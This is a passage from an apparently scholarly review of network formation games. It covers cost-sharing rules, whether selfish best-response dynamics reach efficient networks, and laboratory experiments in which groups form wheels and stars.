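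Competition does less harm when each provider chooses only the location of one facility. Rossin reports a theorem by Adrian Vetta about such a game, in which providers bid for customers in the same way. If facilities cost nothing to build, every equilibrium achieves at least half of the best possible total.

### What a plan or a rule can achieve

If an operator proposed the cheap cable to all ten firms, none would want to leave it. Under equal splitting, a proposal can reduce the worst loss from a factor of *k* to at most *H*(*k*). Players who can form groups may achieve a similar reduction without an operator. Bilò and colleagues report that Susanne Albers proved that, in undirected networks, an equilibrium that no group can improve on costs at most on the order of log *k* times the optimum.

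A plan can also specify payments. For the three players at the hub, a plan to build the shared link would fail if they had to split its cost equally, but it would last if they paid 0.5, 0.3 and 0.21. Finding the cheapest equilibrium under equal splitting is NP-complete, so it probably takes impractically long in large networks. Hoefer describes a fast method for cases where players have a common source and can split costs freely. The resulting network costs at most 1.55 times the optimum, and no player could save more than a small percentage by leaving.

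A rule can sometimes remove the bad equilibrium without anyone proposing a better one. Suppose one of the firms using the expensive cable had to pay its entire cost. That firm would move to the cheap cable, the next firm would face the same bill, and soon all would have moved. But *Resource-Aware Protocols for Network Cost-Sharing Games* (2020) shows the limits of this approach when players start from different places and need to reach a common destination. A rule that charges users exactly what the links cost cannot guarantee a price of anarchy below *k*, even if it takes account of which links are available. If the rule is allowed to overcharge users, it still cannot guarantee one below √*k*.

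A rule could instead divide the profits from a network that rival providers build jointly. *Co-Investment with Payoff-Sharing Mechanism for Cooperative Decision-Making in Network Design Games* (2025) compares operators who design their networks separately with operators who invest together, and proves that its sharing rule gives a unique division of the gains. In Rossin's first model, joint investment would remove the reason to build the second link, because the pair earns 1.1 from one link and 0.2 from two.

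A planner can also choose the links instead of leaving that choice to the players. In a scheme by Hervé Moulin, users state which points they need connected, and the planner builds the cheapest network that meets all the demands. *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* (2026) contrasts this scheme with equal splitting. Users no longer choose routes, so they cannot end up in a bad equilibrium of route choices, but the planner has to know the cost of every possible link.

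## Whether step-by-step selfish changes reach the efficient network

A group may never reach an efficient equilibrium even when one exists. For example, the firms that share the expensive cable would all gain by moving together, but none gains by moving alone. To learn where players end up, theorists add a rule for how players revise their links and follow the changes from a given starting network.

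### When one player pays for a link

*A Noncooperative Model of Network Formation* (Bala and Goyal, 2000) lets players revise their links repeatedly. A player who revises picks a best response to the others' current links, without considering how they will react, and chooses at random among equally good options. The buyer of a link pays its whole price *c*. Each piece of information is worth 1 and keeps its full value as it travels through the network. Information flows only to the buyer in one version of the model and to both players in the other.

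Only strict equilibria last, because indifferent players may switch. Suppose links are one-way and A and B have both bought a link to C. A could link to B instead and still hear C. A would lose nothing by switching, so nobody receives two links in a strict equilibrium. In any equilibrium that has links, everyone hears everyone, so each of the *n* players must receive exactly one link and buy at least one. That makes *n* links in total, so each player buys exactly one and the links form a wheel.

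With two-way links, if A has bought a link to B, and B also has a link with C, A could link to C instead and reach the same players. A strict equilibrium allows no equally good alternative, so a player who receives a link has no other links. One player, the centre of a star, must therefore buy all the links. Each link brings the centre only one piece of information, so the centre keeps its links only if *c* is below 1.

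| Link price *c* | One-way: strict equilibria | One-way: efficient | Two-way: strict equilibria | Two-way: efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Wheel | Wheel | Star, centre pays | Any tree |
| 1 to *n* − 1 | Wheel or empty | Wheel | Empty | Any tree |
| *n* − 1 to *n* | Empty | Empty | Empty | Any tree |
| Above *n* | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |

When links are two-way and the price of a link is between 1 and *n*, step-by-step selfish changes do poorly at reaching the efficient network. With five players and a price of 2, a tree has a total payoff of 25 − 8 = 17, compared with 5 for the empty network. Galeotti (2005), in *On Social and Economic Networks*, attributes this loss to the player at the centre of the star, who ignores what each link is worth to everyone else.

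### How best responses find the wheel

When one-way links cost less than 1, players reach the wheel with certainty from any starting network. Bala and Goyal proved this in their working paper, assuming that players have some inertia, meaning each has some chance of leaving its links unchanged in any period. This means there is always a chance that only one player moves, and they proved the result by finding a series of these single moves that leads to the wheel.

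In an example with four players, each link costs 0.5. D has bought links to A, B and C, and each of them has bought a link to D. Everyone hears everyone, but the network has six links and a wheel needs only four. B can switch its link from D to A at no loss, since A hears everyone through D. C can then switch its link from D to B. D now needs only its link to C, because C hears B and B hears A. D drops its links to A and B, which saves it 1 and leaves a wheel.

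The general argument builds the same kind of chain. It starts with any player D, who responds and then hears everyone. Among the other players, at least one player, or one group of players who all hear one another, hears nobody else except perhaps through D. A player in that position can do no better than a single link to D. The next player links to that one, and so on, until D can replace all its links with one link to the last player in the chain.

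Every move in the series has some chance of happening, so from any network, players have at least a chance *p* > 0 of reaching a wheel within a fixed number of periods. The chance that they still haven't reached one after *k* such stretches is at most (1 − *p*)^*k*, which shrinks to zero as *k* grows. Once they form a wheel, nobody moves again.

This kind of proof doesn't rule out very long waits, but convergence was fast in simulations. Seven players can form about four trillion one-way networks, yet simulations that started from random networks converged in fewer than 40 periods on average when each player had a 40% chance of reconsidering its links in a period. Convergence was slower when players seldom reconsidered, and also when nearly all of them did so at once, because their changes interfered with one another. If every player reconsiders in every period, the process may never converge.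 Bala and Goyal describe a four-player example in which simultaneous best responses alternate between two networks forever.

### Where players end up with no links

When a one-way link costs between 1 and *n* − 1, players are certain to end up in either a wheel or the empty network, and chance can decide which. Suppose a link costs 1.5 and three players form a star, with player 1 at the centre and links in both directions between player 1 and each of the others. Player 2 can switch its link from player 1 to player 3 without losing anything. Player 1 then drops its link to player 3, leaving a wheel worth 4.5.

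But if player 1 moves first, it drops both its links, because they cost 3 and bring it only 2. Player 3 then switches its link to player 2, through whom it can still hear player 1. Player 2 now hears only player 1, which isn't worth the 1.5 its link costs, so it drops the link. Player 3 then does the same, which leaves the empty network, worth 3.

In simulations that started from random networks, with link prices between 1 and 2, four players ended in the empty network only once or twice in 2,000 runs, and larger groups never did. But players who start with no links never buy one at these prices, because the first link is worth only 1 to its buyer.

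When two-way links have the same price of 1.5, three players eventually reach the empty network with certainty, even if they start from an efficient one. Suppose players 1 and 2 have each bought a link to player 3. This is an equilibrium, but player 1 can switch its link to player 2 at no loss. Player 2 then reaches only player 3 through its own link, so it drops that link. Player 1 may then drop its link too. If player 3 reconnects first, the network is efficient again, but the same changes can recur, and only the empty network is permanent.

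This result depends on information losing no value as it travels. *Two-way flow networks with small decay* notes that even very slight losses change which networks are strict equilibria, and that any star can then be a strict equilibrium. Suppose that information keeps 90% of its value at each step, and four outer players each pay 2 for a link to the centre. An outer player gains 3.33 from its link. If it linked to another outer player instead, it would gain only 3.17, because most of the group would be one step further away. Outer players are no longer indifferent between these links, which is what caused the drift, so the star lasts. The empty network is still a strict equilibrium.

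For one-way links that lose value, Bala and Goyal had only preliminary simulations when they wrote the working paper. In these simulations, groups of moderate size usually settled on a network, often one made up of several small wheels with links between them.

### Pairs who meet at random

Selfish changes seem much less likely to lead to the efficient network when both players have to agree to a link. *A Dynamic Model of Network Formation* (Watts, 2001) starts the connections model from the empty network and picks one pair of players at random in each period. An unlinked pair adds a link if at least one of them would gain and neither would lose. If the pair is already linked, either player can cut the link. The price of a link lies between δ − δ² and δ, a range in which the star is both efficient and pairwise stable.

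With four players, δ = 0.5 and *c* = 0.4, the first two to meet, A and B, form a link because each gains 0.1.

- With probability 4/5, the next link joins one of these two, say A, to a third player, C. A is now the middle of a three-player line.
- With probability 1/5, the other two players link to each other first. Whichever link then joins the two pairs, the result is a line of four.

In the first case, player D is still alone and is willing to link with anyone. If D meets A first, the group forms a star. If D meets B or C first, the group forms a line of four, which is stable and so stays in place. The chance of a star is therefore 4/5 × 1/3, or about 27%.

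Players who have started building another network cannot later turn it into a star. The future centre would at some point have to accept a link to someone already two steps away who brings it no closer to anyone else. The centre gains only δ − δ² from such a link, which is less than the link's cost. The star can therefore form only if every newcomer meets the centre before forming any other link. Once the star has *k* ≥ 3 players, the next new link goes to the centre with probability 2/(*n* + *k* − 1).

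| Players | Chance of reaching the star |
|---|---|
| 3 | 100% |
| 4 | 27% |
| 5 | 4.8% |
| 6 | 0.6% |
| 10 | About 1 in 3.4 million |

Watts proved that the chance of reaching exactly the best network approaches zero as the group grows, but the loss from missing it may be modest. Four players who end in a line earn a total of 1.85 instead of 2.1, and on average the process gives four players about 91% of the highest possible total.

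When a link costs more than δ, no pair that meets will form one, so the network stays empty and players lose all the value of the efficient network. Jackson describes a process he studied with Watts in which a pair occasionally does the opposite of what it wants. These mistakes let players leave the empty network, and over time they spend most periods in the networks that are easiest to reach by mistake and hardest to leave. The process does not favour networks for being efficient.

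### Changes that never stop

Players may also keep changing their links without ever reaching a stable network. Jackson gives an example with four traders, who gain from being in a larger network but pay for their own links.

| Links | Payoffs of players 1, 2, 3, 4 | Total | Next change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 and 3–4 | 7, 7, 7, 7 | 28 | 2 and 3 add a link |
| 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4 | 13, 8, 8, 13 | 42 | 3 cuts its link to 4 |
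| 1–2 and 2–3 | 11, 6, 11, 0 | 28 | 2 cuts its link to 3 |
| 1–2 | 7, 7, 0, 0 | 14 | 3 and 4 add a link |

The last change brings back the first network. Each change benefits those who make it, and the group keeps passing through the best of the four networks without staying there.

In the total-distance game, by contrast, the star is an equilibrium at every price from 1 upwards. Kawald and Lenzner (2012), in *On Dynamics in Selfish Network Creation*, nevertheless found that players can keep returning to the same networks even if every move is the best one available. Their example has seven players in a line, numbered 1 to 7, and works at any price between 7 and 8. At a price of 7.5, the costs are as follows.

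| Move | Mover's cost before and after | Group's total cost afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting line | – | 157 |
| Player 1 moves its link from 2 to 5 | 28.5, 22.5 | 145 |
| Player 2 buys a link to 6 | 19, 18.5 | 132.5 |
| Player 5 drops its link to 6 | 16.5, 16 | 157 |

The players are in a line again, but 2 and 5 have changed places. Three more moves, with the roles of 2 and 5 exchanged, restore the original line. The first two moves help the group, but the third lowers player 5's cost by only 0.5 and raises the others' combined cost by 25. A star would have a total cost of 117, and the players never get near it.

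A different order of moves might break this cycle. Kawald and Lenzner also looked for a cycle in this game where only one player wants to move at each step, but they could construct one only by making some links impossible to build. If the seven players can build only the links of the starting line, a link between 1 and 5, and a link between 2 and 6, there is exactly one improving move at each step of the cycle, so the players never stop. Requiring both players to agree to a link and split its price equally did not help either, and it made the problem worse in the total-distance game.

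*A bounded-degree network formation game* studies players who can each have only a limited number of links. If *n* players take turns choosing best responses, every player can reach every other after at most *n*² steps, but from some starting networks the players may keep changing their links forever.

### When a potential function rules cycles out

The equal-split game cannot have cycles, because every move that saves the mover money lowers the game's potential function. Jackson describes a corresponding test for links that need consent. Cycles are impossible if each network can be assigned a number that rises with every change the players would want to make.

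A simple case is a total-distance game on a tree in which players can only move links, not buy or drop them. Suppose a player moves the far end of a link and so reduces their total distance to the players on the other side of it. Everyone on the player's own side reaches the other side through the same link, so their total distances fall by the same amount. Distances within each side do not change. Every selfish move therefore lowers the group's total distance, so the moves must eventually stop.

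Kawald and Lenzner report that selfish changes to a tree network stop quickly if the player with the highest cost always acts next and only a link's buyer can move it. With 100 players, the changes stop after at most 97 moves. The final tree need not be a star, and in large groups it can cost many times as much as a star. If the network has even one extra link, which creates a loop, the changes are no longer guaranteed to stop.

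*The Strength of Local Structures in Decentralized Network Formation* (Betancourt, 2025) gives a general condition for games in which players choose one-way links alone to have an exact potential. An exact potential is a function of the network that changes by exactly the mover's gain whenever a player changes their links. The paper breaks each player's payoff into the values of the structures in the network, such as a single link, a pair of mutual links or a triangle. The game has an exact potential if and only if all players with an outgoing link in a structure value that structure equally.

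A two-player example shows why. Each player can send the other a link, which lowers the sender's payoff by 1. If both send links, player 1 receives a benefit of *v*₁ and player 2 a benefit of *v*₂. If player 1 links first, the movers' gains are −1 and then *v*₂ − 1. If player 2 links first, they are −1 and then *v*₁ − 1. A potential changes by the mover's gain at each step, and its total change must be the same along both routes, so *v*₁ and *v*₂ must be equal. This condition is stricter than necessary to avoid cycles, since a function that rises by any amount whenever the mover gains would also rule them out.

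When a game has a potential, selfish changes eventually stop, but not necessarily at the efficient network. Suppose two players each gain 1.5 if they both link to each other. Having both links is efficient, with a total payoff of 3 − 2 = 1. The potential counts the 1.5 only once, so it is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, below the empty network's 0. Betancourt also lets chance affect each decision, which makes a network's long-run probability proportional to the exponential of its potential. In this example, the players have no links 43% of the time and both links 26% of the time.

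In large networks of this kind, a small change in the value of links can cause a large, sudden change in their number. Betancourt gives the example of a tax on trade that breaks a trading network apart.

Other aims can also keep players out of cycles. In *A Network Formation Game for Katz Centrality Maximization* (2026), each player divides a fixed budget among its links to become as central as possible. Centrality counts both direct and indirect connections, with less weight on longer routes. Centralities only rise as players respond to one another, and their responses converge to the set of equilibria. At an equilibrium, no player can become more central by changing only how it divides its own budget, but the group might still be able to do better.

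### Players who look ahead

All these players judge a change by its immediate effect. Morbitzer, Buskens and colleagues (2014) use the term "microfoundations" for a model's assumptions about how people decide, such as this one. Changing these assumptions can change which network the process ends at.

In Watts's four-player example, a player who looks ahead could try to turn the line A–B–C–D into a star. A earns 0.475 at the end of the line and would earn 0.6 as an outer player in a star centred on C. A could cut its link to B, temporarily earn 0, and then offer C a link. A short-sighted C would agree, because the new link would raise its payoff from 0.2 to 0.3.

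A far-sighted C might not do so, because it earned 0.45 in the line and would earn that again if A gave up and returned to B. Every player would like a star with someone else at its centre, so players who look ahead can escape a network that nobody improves but end up in a contest over who gives way.

Foresight is more useful for protecting a network from a selfish cut. In the five-player wheel with δ = 0.5 and *c* = 0.6, a player who cuts a link raises its payoff from 0.3 to 0.3375. But its remaining neighbour then gains 0.1 by cutting the link between them, which leaves the first player with nothing. A player who expects this will keep both links. Foresight does not protect the star at these values, because its centre is better off alone.

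Jackson's survey lists several early models of far-sighted players and suggests that they suit small groups whose members know one another well. In a large network, few people can predict how others will react to a new link. Betancourt points out that Dutta and co-authors, who developed one of these models, prove that equilibria exist when players look ahead but give no practical way to calculate how likely each network is.

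### Simulated players

Cycles seem to be rare. Kawald and Lenzner simulated several million runs of games in which players, on their turn, buy, drop or move one link, whichever helps them most. Every run reached a stable network. In the total-distance version, none took more than seven changes per player. The starting networks were random, with one to four links per player, and the link price ranged from a tenth of the number of players to the full number. Players first dropped many links, then mostly moved links, and finally dropped more. Almost all the stable networks were stars, and therefore efficient.

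This is nearly the opposite of Watts's result, and the rules explain much of the difference. In the total-distance game, a player at the end of a four-player line can create a star in one step by moving its link one place inwards. The move reduces the player's total distance from 6 to 5 and needs nobody's permission. In Watts's process, the same player would have to cut its link first and have no links for a while. Simulations with random starting networks suggest that players who can move links freely seldom get stuck, but such simulations cannot rule out rare failures.

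Other simulations test whether selfish players produce networks that resemble real ones. In *Selfish Creation of Social Networks*, Bilò, Friedrich and colleagues (2020) assume that a link needs both players' consent and costs less if the two are already close, as friends of friends are. From sparse starting networks, their simulated players reached stable networks with short distances, many triangles and a few players with very many links, all of which are common in real social networks. This resemblance is not evidence of efficiency, which the paper treats separately by proving limits on how much efficiency is lost when players act selfishly.

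Since 2025, researchers have also let language models choose their own contacts or collaborators, and have mainly measured the shape of the resulting networks. In one experiment with 100 such agents, those that were already prominent attracted more links, and weaker models sometimes became more central than stronger ones. The experiment also measured the group's performance, which improved when the experimenters strengthened the pull towards prominent agents if these were the stronger models, or weakened it if weaker models were becoming central. The networks the agents chose therefore left room for improvement, but the experiment compared only different rules for choosing partners, so it does not show how far those networks were from an efficient one.

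## Laboratory experiments with small groups who choose only their links

In Bala and Goyal's one-way information game, players who keep choosing best responses are certain to reach the wheel if links are cheap. Small groups in experiments often reach it too, although many participants do not choose best responses. The groups have much more trouble forming stars.

### Wheels with one-way links

Callander and Plott (2002), in *Principles of Network Development and Evolution*, ran the one-way game with twelve groups of six students at the California Institute of Technology. A link cost 15 cents and lasted one round, and each piece of information a player held was worth 20 or 25 cents. Five groups played 10 to 16 rounds in which all six players chose at once and the experimenters then drew the network on a board. The other seven groups played 16 to 19 two-minute rounds in which players could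 watch the network on a screen and change their links at any moment for 5 cents per change.

A group counted as settled if it formed the same network three rounds in a row. Eight of the twelve groups settled, and seven of these formed a wheel, which is the efficient network. The eighth settled on an equilibrium with surplus links. Each surplus link cost 20 cents including the fee, or just under 3% of the $7.80 per round that a wheel would have earned the group.

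In the four groups that never settled, the number of pieces of information players received per link they paid for showed no reliable upward trend with practice. In a wheel, that number is six. One group formed a wheel in rounds 4, 11, 12 and 15 but left it each time, although any player who changed a link alone would have earned less.

Callander and Plott then raised the price of links between neighbouring seats to 30 cents for three of the groups that had settled. All three had formed a wheel around the table, made up entirely of such links. The wheel was still an equilibrium, because a player who switched to a cheaper link would save 15 cents but lose at least 25 cents' worth of information. However, each group now earned only 88% of what it would earn in a wheel without neighbouring links. All three groups moved to one of these better wheels and settled there, taking between five and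 eleven rounds. The firms sharing an expensive cable could not make this kind of joint move by changing one at a time.

Individual players did not behave as Bala and Goyal assume. In the five groups that chose simultaneously, none of the thirty participants picked a best response in every round. For seventeen of them, a different rule fitted better than best response: buy one link, to the next seat round the table, even if another choice would pay more immediately. Best response fitted better for twelve, and the two rules fitted equally well for one. Callander and Plott interpret the seat rule as teaching, in which players give up some money now to show the others which network the group should form. In the two groups that settled, four or five players were following the rule before the wheel formed, and the others then adopted it. In the other three groups, some players never adopted it.

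### The same game with two-way links

Falk and Kosfeld (2003), in *It's all about Connections*, compared one-way and two-way links. They recruited 160 students in Zurich and assigned 32 to each of five versions of the game. Participants played in three successive groups of four, for five rounds each. In each round, everyone chose their links at the same time. After each round they saw all the links, and each participant drew the network on paper. Every person a player could reach, including themselves, was worth 10 points.

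| Flow and link price | Strict equilibrium | Any equilibrium | Efficient network | Equilibrium kept in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way, 5 | 41% | 48% | 41% | 93% |
| One-way, 15 | 52% | 52% | 52% | 82% |
| One-way, 25 | 59% | 59% | 49% | 100% |
| Two-way, 5 | 0% | 31% | 31% | 42% |
| Two-way, 15 | 0% | 9% | 33% | 11% |

The first three percentage columns are shares of the 120 networks formed in each version. With one-way links, the efficient network is always a wheel, and groups learned to form it. Four people who each bought one link at random would form a wheel 7% of the time. Averaged over the three prices, groups reached an equilibrium in 13% of first rounds and 83% of last rounds.

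At the lowest price, groups did better than the share of efficient networks suggests. Their usual mistake was buying too many links, and a wheel with one extra link would still earn 135 of a possible 140 points, or 96%.

At prices of 15 and 25, best-responding players who started with no links would never buy one. But at 15, participants bought exactly one link in 98% of their choices and never formed the empty network. At 25, 10% of the networks were empty.

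With two-way links, theory predicts a star whose centre pays for every link when the price of a link is 5, and an empty network when it is 15. Neither appeared in 240 networks. At both prices any tree is efficient, and groups formed one about a third of the time. At a price of 15, nearly three-quarters of these efficient networks were not equilibria, so in each of those at least one player could have earned more by changing links.

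At a link price of 5, a group that connected three players in a line and left out the fourth would earn 90 points instead of 145, or 62% of the maximum. Groups most often bought four links at this price, one more than needed to connect everyone. If everyone was connected, the extra link would reduce the group's earnings by only 5 points. At a price of 15, groups most often bought three links, and players chose to buy no links 26% of the time.

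### Groups with one unusual player

Real networks often have a hub, such as a researcher with many co-authors, and the people in them are not identical. *In search of stars* (Goeree, Riedl and Ule, 2005) therefore tested whether one unusual player would help a group form a star. In Amsterdam and at the California Institute of Technology, 39 groups of six people played 30 rounds each. Links worked in both directions, and everyone chose at the same time. An ordinary player was worth 16 points to a direct contact, 12 to someone two links away and 9 to someone three links away. An ordinary link cost 24 points.

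With six identical players, the only equilibria are the empty network and a star in which the outer players pay for the links. Some groups instead had a player who could buy links for 7, a player who was worth twice as much to everyone else, or one of each. Participants saw the network and their own payoff after every round. In some groups they knew from the start who the unusual player was, while in others they knew only that there was one.

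| Unusual player | Identity known? | Equilibria, all rounds | Stars, last five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 2 of 35 |
| Cheap links | Yes | 2% | 5 of 30 |
| Cheap links | No | 9% | 8 of 30 |
| High value | Yes | 41% | 15 of 20 |
| High value | No | 51% | 25 of 30 |
| One of each | Yes | 33% | 19 of 20 |
| One of each | No | 27% | 18 of 30 |

Identical players never reached an equilibrium in 210 rounds. They got closer with practice, and in the last five rounds 31% of their networks were stars or one link away from a star. Even then, fewer than half of the players kept the same links from one round to the next.

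A high-value player changed this, probably because a link to that player brings 32 points and costs 24, so it is worth buying even if nobody else has linked to them. A link to an ordinary player without contacts brings only 16 points, so a buyer has to expect others to link to that player too. Each link the high-value player receives then makes them a more attractive contact for the rest.

In groups whose only unusual member was a high-value player, every star formed in the last five rounds was efficient. In groups with one high-value player and one cheap-link player, the efficient star has the cheap-link player at the centre, paying for all five links, and gives the group 429 points in total. When identities were known, groups never formed it. In 19 of the last 20 rounds they formed a star around the high-value player, paid for by the others, which gives 377 points, or 88% of the maximum.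 No player could gain by changing only their own links, so these groups had coordinated almost perfectly on a stable but inefficient network.

### Stars among identical players

Groups can form stars without an unusual player if people do not all have to choose at the same time. In *A network experiment in continuous time*, Berninghaus, Ehrhart and Ott (2006) let participants change their links whenever they liked. The experiment used a modified version of Bala and Goyal's two-way game, in which the strict equilibria were the empty network or stars whose links the outer players paid for, depending on the price of a link. Almost all groups reached a strict equilibrium at least once.

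These groups several times gave up one star and built another around a different player. In a star paid for by the outer players, the centre has the best position and pays nothing for it, so taking turns at the centre evens out earnings over time.

Falk and Kosfeld describe a similar arrangement outside the laboratory, among the Maring people of New Guinea. One clan periodically holds a large pork feast for the neighbouring clans, where they also trade, exchange information and arrange marriages. The host is the centre of a star and bears the cost, but its guests must host feasts of their own in later years.

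### Why stars fail

Falk and Kosfeld mainly blame unequal payoffs. In their predicted star at a price of 5, the centre earns 25 points and everyone else earns 40. Falk and Kosfeld use a model by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt in which people lose satisfaction when others earn more than they do. A centre who minds each point of the average gap at least as much as losing a point of their own earnings would rather cut every link, so that all four players earn 10. Fehr and Schmidt estimate that about 40% of people are this averse to earning less than others.

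That estimate does not rule out stars, however. If 40% of people would refuse to be the centre, 97% of randomly chosen groups of four would still contain someone who preferred the star to no network. But this person might prefer even more to let someone else pay.

The way participants revised their links is better evidence of inequality aversion. Those who had just faced larger payoff gaps were more likely to change their links, even after Falk and Kosfeld controlled for whether a participant's last choice had been a best response. The effect was stronger with two-way links.

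Falk and Kosfeld also point out that equilibria became rarer when the price of a two-way link rose from 5 to 15, which widens the payoff gaps but makes it no harder to decide who pays. This is weaker evidence of inequality aversion than it looks, because groups formed trees about equally often at the two prices, and fewer trees count as equilibria when links are expensive. The drop from 31% to 9% could therefore occur even if people were just as willing to accept unequal payoffs at the higher price. Inequality aversion also cannot explain why no group formed the empty network at a price of 15, since everyone earns the same in it. A wish to raise the group's total payoff would explain that better.

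The results of Goeree and colleagues make it hard to blame the payoff gap alone.

| Star in groups of six | Centre earns | Each outer player earns | Stars of any kind, last five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical players, outer players pay | 80 | 40 | 6% |
| High-value centre, outer players pay | 80 | 56 | 75–83% |
| Cheap-link centre pays | 45 | 64 | 17–27% |

The star with a cheap-link centre has the smallest earnings gap, but groups with such a player seldom formed any star. Envy still seems to matter to some extent, because in three of the four kinds of group, ordinary players were more likely to change their links after earning less than others. In the fourth kind, where the only unusual player was the high-value one, this effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

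A second explanation is that identical players cannot agree on who should be the centre. A star needs one player to behave differently from the rest, whereas in a wheel everyone does the same thing. Falk and Kosfeld reason that if this were the whole problem, a group that had found an equilibrium would stay in it. With two-way links, groups mostly left their equilibrium immediately. But none of these equilibria was strict, so some players could change their links without lowering their own payoff. Some of the departures may have occurred because several players made such changes at the same time.

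Goeree and colleagues tested this more directly by hiding players' identities in some groups. Announcing the unusual player did not produce stars quickly, as it should have if groups only needed to know whom to put at the centre. Among groups that knew they had one high-value and one cheap-link player, no stars formed in the first five rounds. In groups where the only unusual player was a high-value one, stars were at least as common by the end when participants had to discover who that player was as when they were told. A cheap-link player was just as easy to identify but rarely became the centre of a star. Experience of where links paid off seems to have mattered more than having an obvious candidate for the centre. In experiments that include larger groups, Choi, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Evidence on Group Size Effects in Network Formation Games*, explain people's choices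 partly by a tendency to link to whoever already has the most links.

Goeree and colleagues suggest why cheap links help so little. A centre who pays for the links can drop one and wait for the outer player to restore it. Until that happens, the centre saves 7 points and loses 16, while the outer player loses all 64. Each centre is therefore tempted to shift the cost to the others, and the network keeps changing. A high-value centre who pays for no links has none to drop. This argument does not explain why groups of identical players failed, because the outer players would also have paid for the links in those groups' equilibrium star.

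Simultaneous choice is the most likely cause of that failure. A star paid for by the outer players was an equilibrium both for Goeree and colleagues' identical players and for those of Berninghaus and colleagues. Goeree and colleagues' players chose simultaneously and formed 2 stars in their last 35 rounds, whereas Berninghaus and colleagues' players could move at any time and almost all their groups reached a strict equilibrium. The two experiments differ in other ways, but *Searching for "Stars"*, by Berninghaus, Ehrhart and colleagues, tested both kinds of timing and also found that groups reached strict equilibria particularly in continuous time. Players who can move at any time can see where others have just linked and join them. If they choose simultaneously, they may all correct the same fault and create a new one.

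Callander and Plott's groups show the same tendency. Two of five settled on a wheel when choices were simultaneous, and six of seven did when choices were continuous. If timing made no difference, a gap at least this large in favour of continuous choice would arise about 15% of the time. The two sets of groups also differed in the value of information, and only one set faced a fee.

Groups with a high-value player formed stars even when players chose their links simultaneously. Simultaneous choice seems to hinder star formation most when no player is worth linking to until others have linked to them.

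### Links that need consent

In all these experiments, one person could create a link alone. Juan Carrillo and Arya Gaduh (2021) studied groups of six in which both players had to agree to a link. Groups tended to settle on a pairwise stable network if the game had one. If it had none, they kept changing their links, like the four traders in Jackson's example. When two networks were stable and one paid more, groups tended to reach the higher-paying one, which pairwise stability alone does not predict.

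Most individual choices in their experiment raised the chooser's immediate payoff. Exceptions were more common when the loss was small or the player could reverse the choice later. In particular, people accepted extra links that they could later cut without anyone's permission. This caution makes sense because restoring a lost link requires the other person's agreement.

In an earlier experiment by Dean Corbae and John Duffy, participants chose their partners and then played a coordination game with them. Extra partners bring extra gains in such a game, but they also expose a player to contagion, in which one person's switch to a worse action leads that person's contacts to switch too. Falk and Kosfeld note that the main aim of the experiment was to learn how choosing partners affects play in the coordination game. It therefore provides less evidence on whether people find an efficient network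 when they choose only their links.

Experiments have given conflicting evidence about how far ahead people look. An experimenter can separate short-sighted from far-sighted players only with a network that one type would keep and the other would change. The experiments by Pantz and Ziegelmeyer that Jackson cites found little foresight, whereas *Myopic or Farsighted?* reports behaviour that short-sighted choice cannot explain. Callander and Plott's participants also looked ahead when they kept buying the link that would complete a wheel, but they needed only to guess that others would eventually copy them, which is much easier than predicting a long chain of reactions.

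## Laboratory experiments with large groups, trade and shared effort

Small groups often form the efficient network when information flows one way (a wheel), but seldom when it flows both ways (a star). Groups of 50 get most of the possible payoff when the star is efficient, but lose most of it when the wheel is.

### From ten players to fifty

Choi and colleagues had 480 people in Valencia play one of Bala and Goyal's two games in groups of 10 or 50. Players could buy and drop links at any time during a six-minute round, and the first minute was practice. Each person a player could reach was worth up to 10 points. A link cost 20 points in groups of 10 and 100 points in groups of 50, to keep incentives similar. Information lost 10% of its value at each step in the two-way game but none in the one-way game.

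The wheel is efficient in the one-way game and the star in the two-way game, but the empty network is also an equilibrium in both. To predict which equilibrium players would reach, Choi and colleagues simulated players who always make the most profitable single change. At every group size, at least 96% of the runs ended in the efficient network, so large groups should do as well as small ones.

| Last 30 seconds of a round | One-way, 10 players | One-way, 50 players | Two-way, 10 players | Two-way, 50 players |
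|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the highest possible payoff | 91% | 37% | 88% | 81% |
| Links bought per player | 1.07 | 1.21 | 0.91 | 1.11 |
| Players in the largest connected part | 93% | 52% | 92% | 96% |

The one-way groups of 50 bought only slightly too many links, but they put them in the wrong places, so many players could not hear one another. A misplaced link does far more damage in a one-way wheel than in a two-way star. If one player in a wheel of 50 moves their link to someone halfway round, half of the players hear only half of the group, and the total payoff falls by 46%. If an outer player in a two-way star moves their link from the centre to another outer player, the total falls by just 0.5%, because everyone can still reach everyone.

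This helps to explain why the one-way groups of 50 had the worst outcome even though their players made better choices than those in the two-way groups of 50. Near the end of a round, 80% of players in the one-way groups were making a best response, compared with 54% in the two-way groups.

Choi and colleagues describe the choices with a simple rule. A player who acts usually picks the best response, sometimes makes a random change, and sometimes links to whoever has the most links. In the one-way groups of 50, the estimated probabilities are 71%, 9% and 20%. In the other three kinds of group, the estimated probability of linking to the player with the most links is at most 4% and could be zero.

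Popularity is a poor guide in the one-way game because someone with twenty players linking to them, but only one link of their own, may know very little. In the two-way game, following popularity does little harm because linking to the best-connected player is often the best response. Simulations based on the rule reproduce the effect of group size and predict that one-way groups of 100 would do even worse than groups of 50. Because Choi and colleagues estimated the probabilities separately for each kind of group, the rule describes how behaviour changed in the large one-way groups but does not explain why people there began to follow popularity.

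Choi and colleagues report that Stefano Caria and Marcel Fafchamps (2020) found the same habit in one-way groups of only six players. These players chose best responses about half the time and obtained less than 70% of the possible gains. They did not choose in continuous time, which may be one reason they did worse than the groups of ten in Valencia.

In the one-way game, less efficient networks were also more unequal. Everyone earns the same in a wheel. In groups of 10, the median player earned 7% less than the top earner. In groups of 50 the gap was 50%, because some players could reach most of the group while others could reach very few. In the two-way game the gap was about 30% at both sizes, as it would be in a star.

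Being at the centre of a large two-way network was less attractive than these final payoffs suggest. A few players bought many links early in the round, apparently hoping to attract others, and dropped them later. Over the paid five minutes, the best-connected player in groups of 50 averaged about −60 points, whereas a player with no links would have earned 10.

### Middlemen and their fees

Players can also use links to trade. Goyal and Vega-Redondo (2005), in *Structural holes in social networks*, assume that any two players connected by links, directly or through others, make a trade of fixed value. The two traders split this value equally with every middleman who lies on all routes between them. A link forms only if both players agree to it, and each pays for it.

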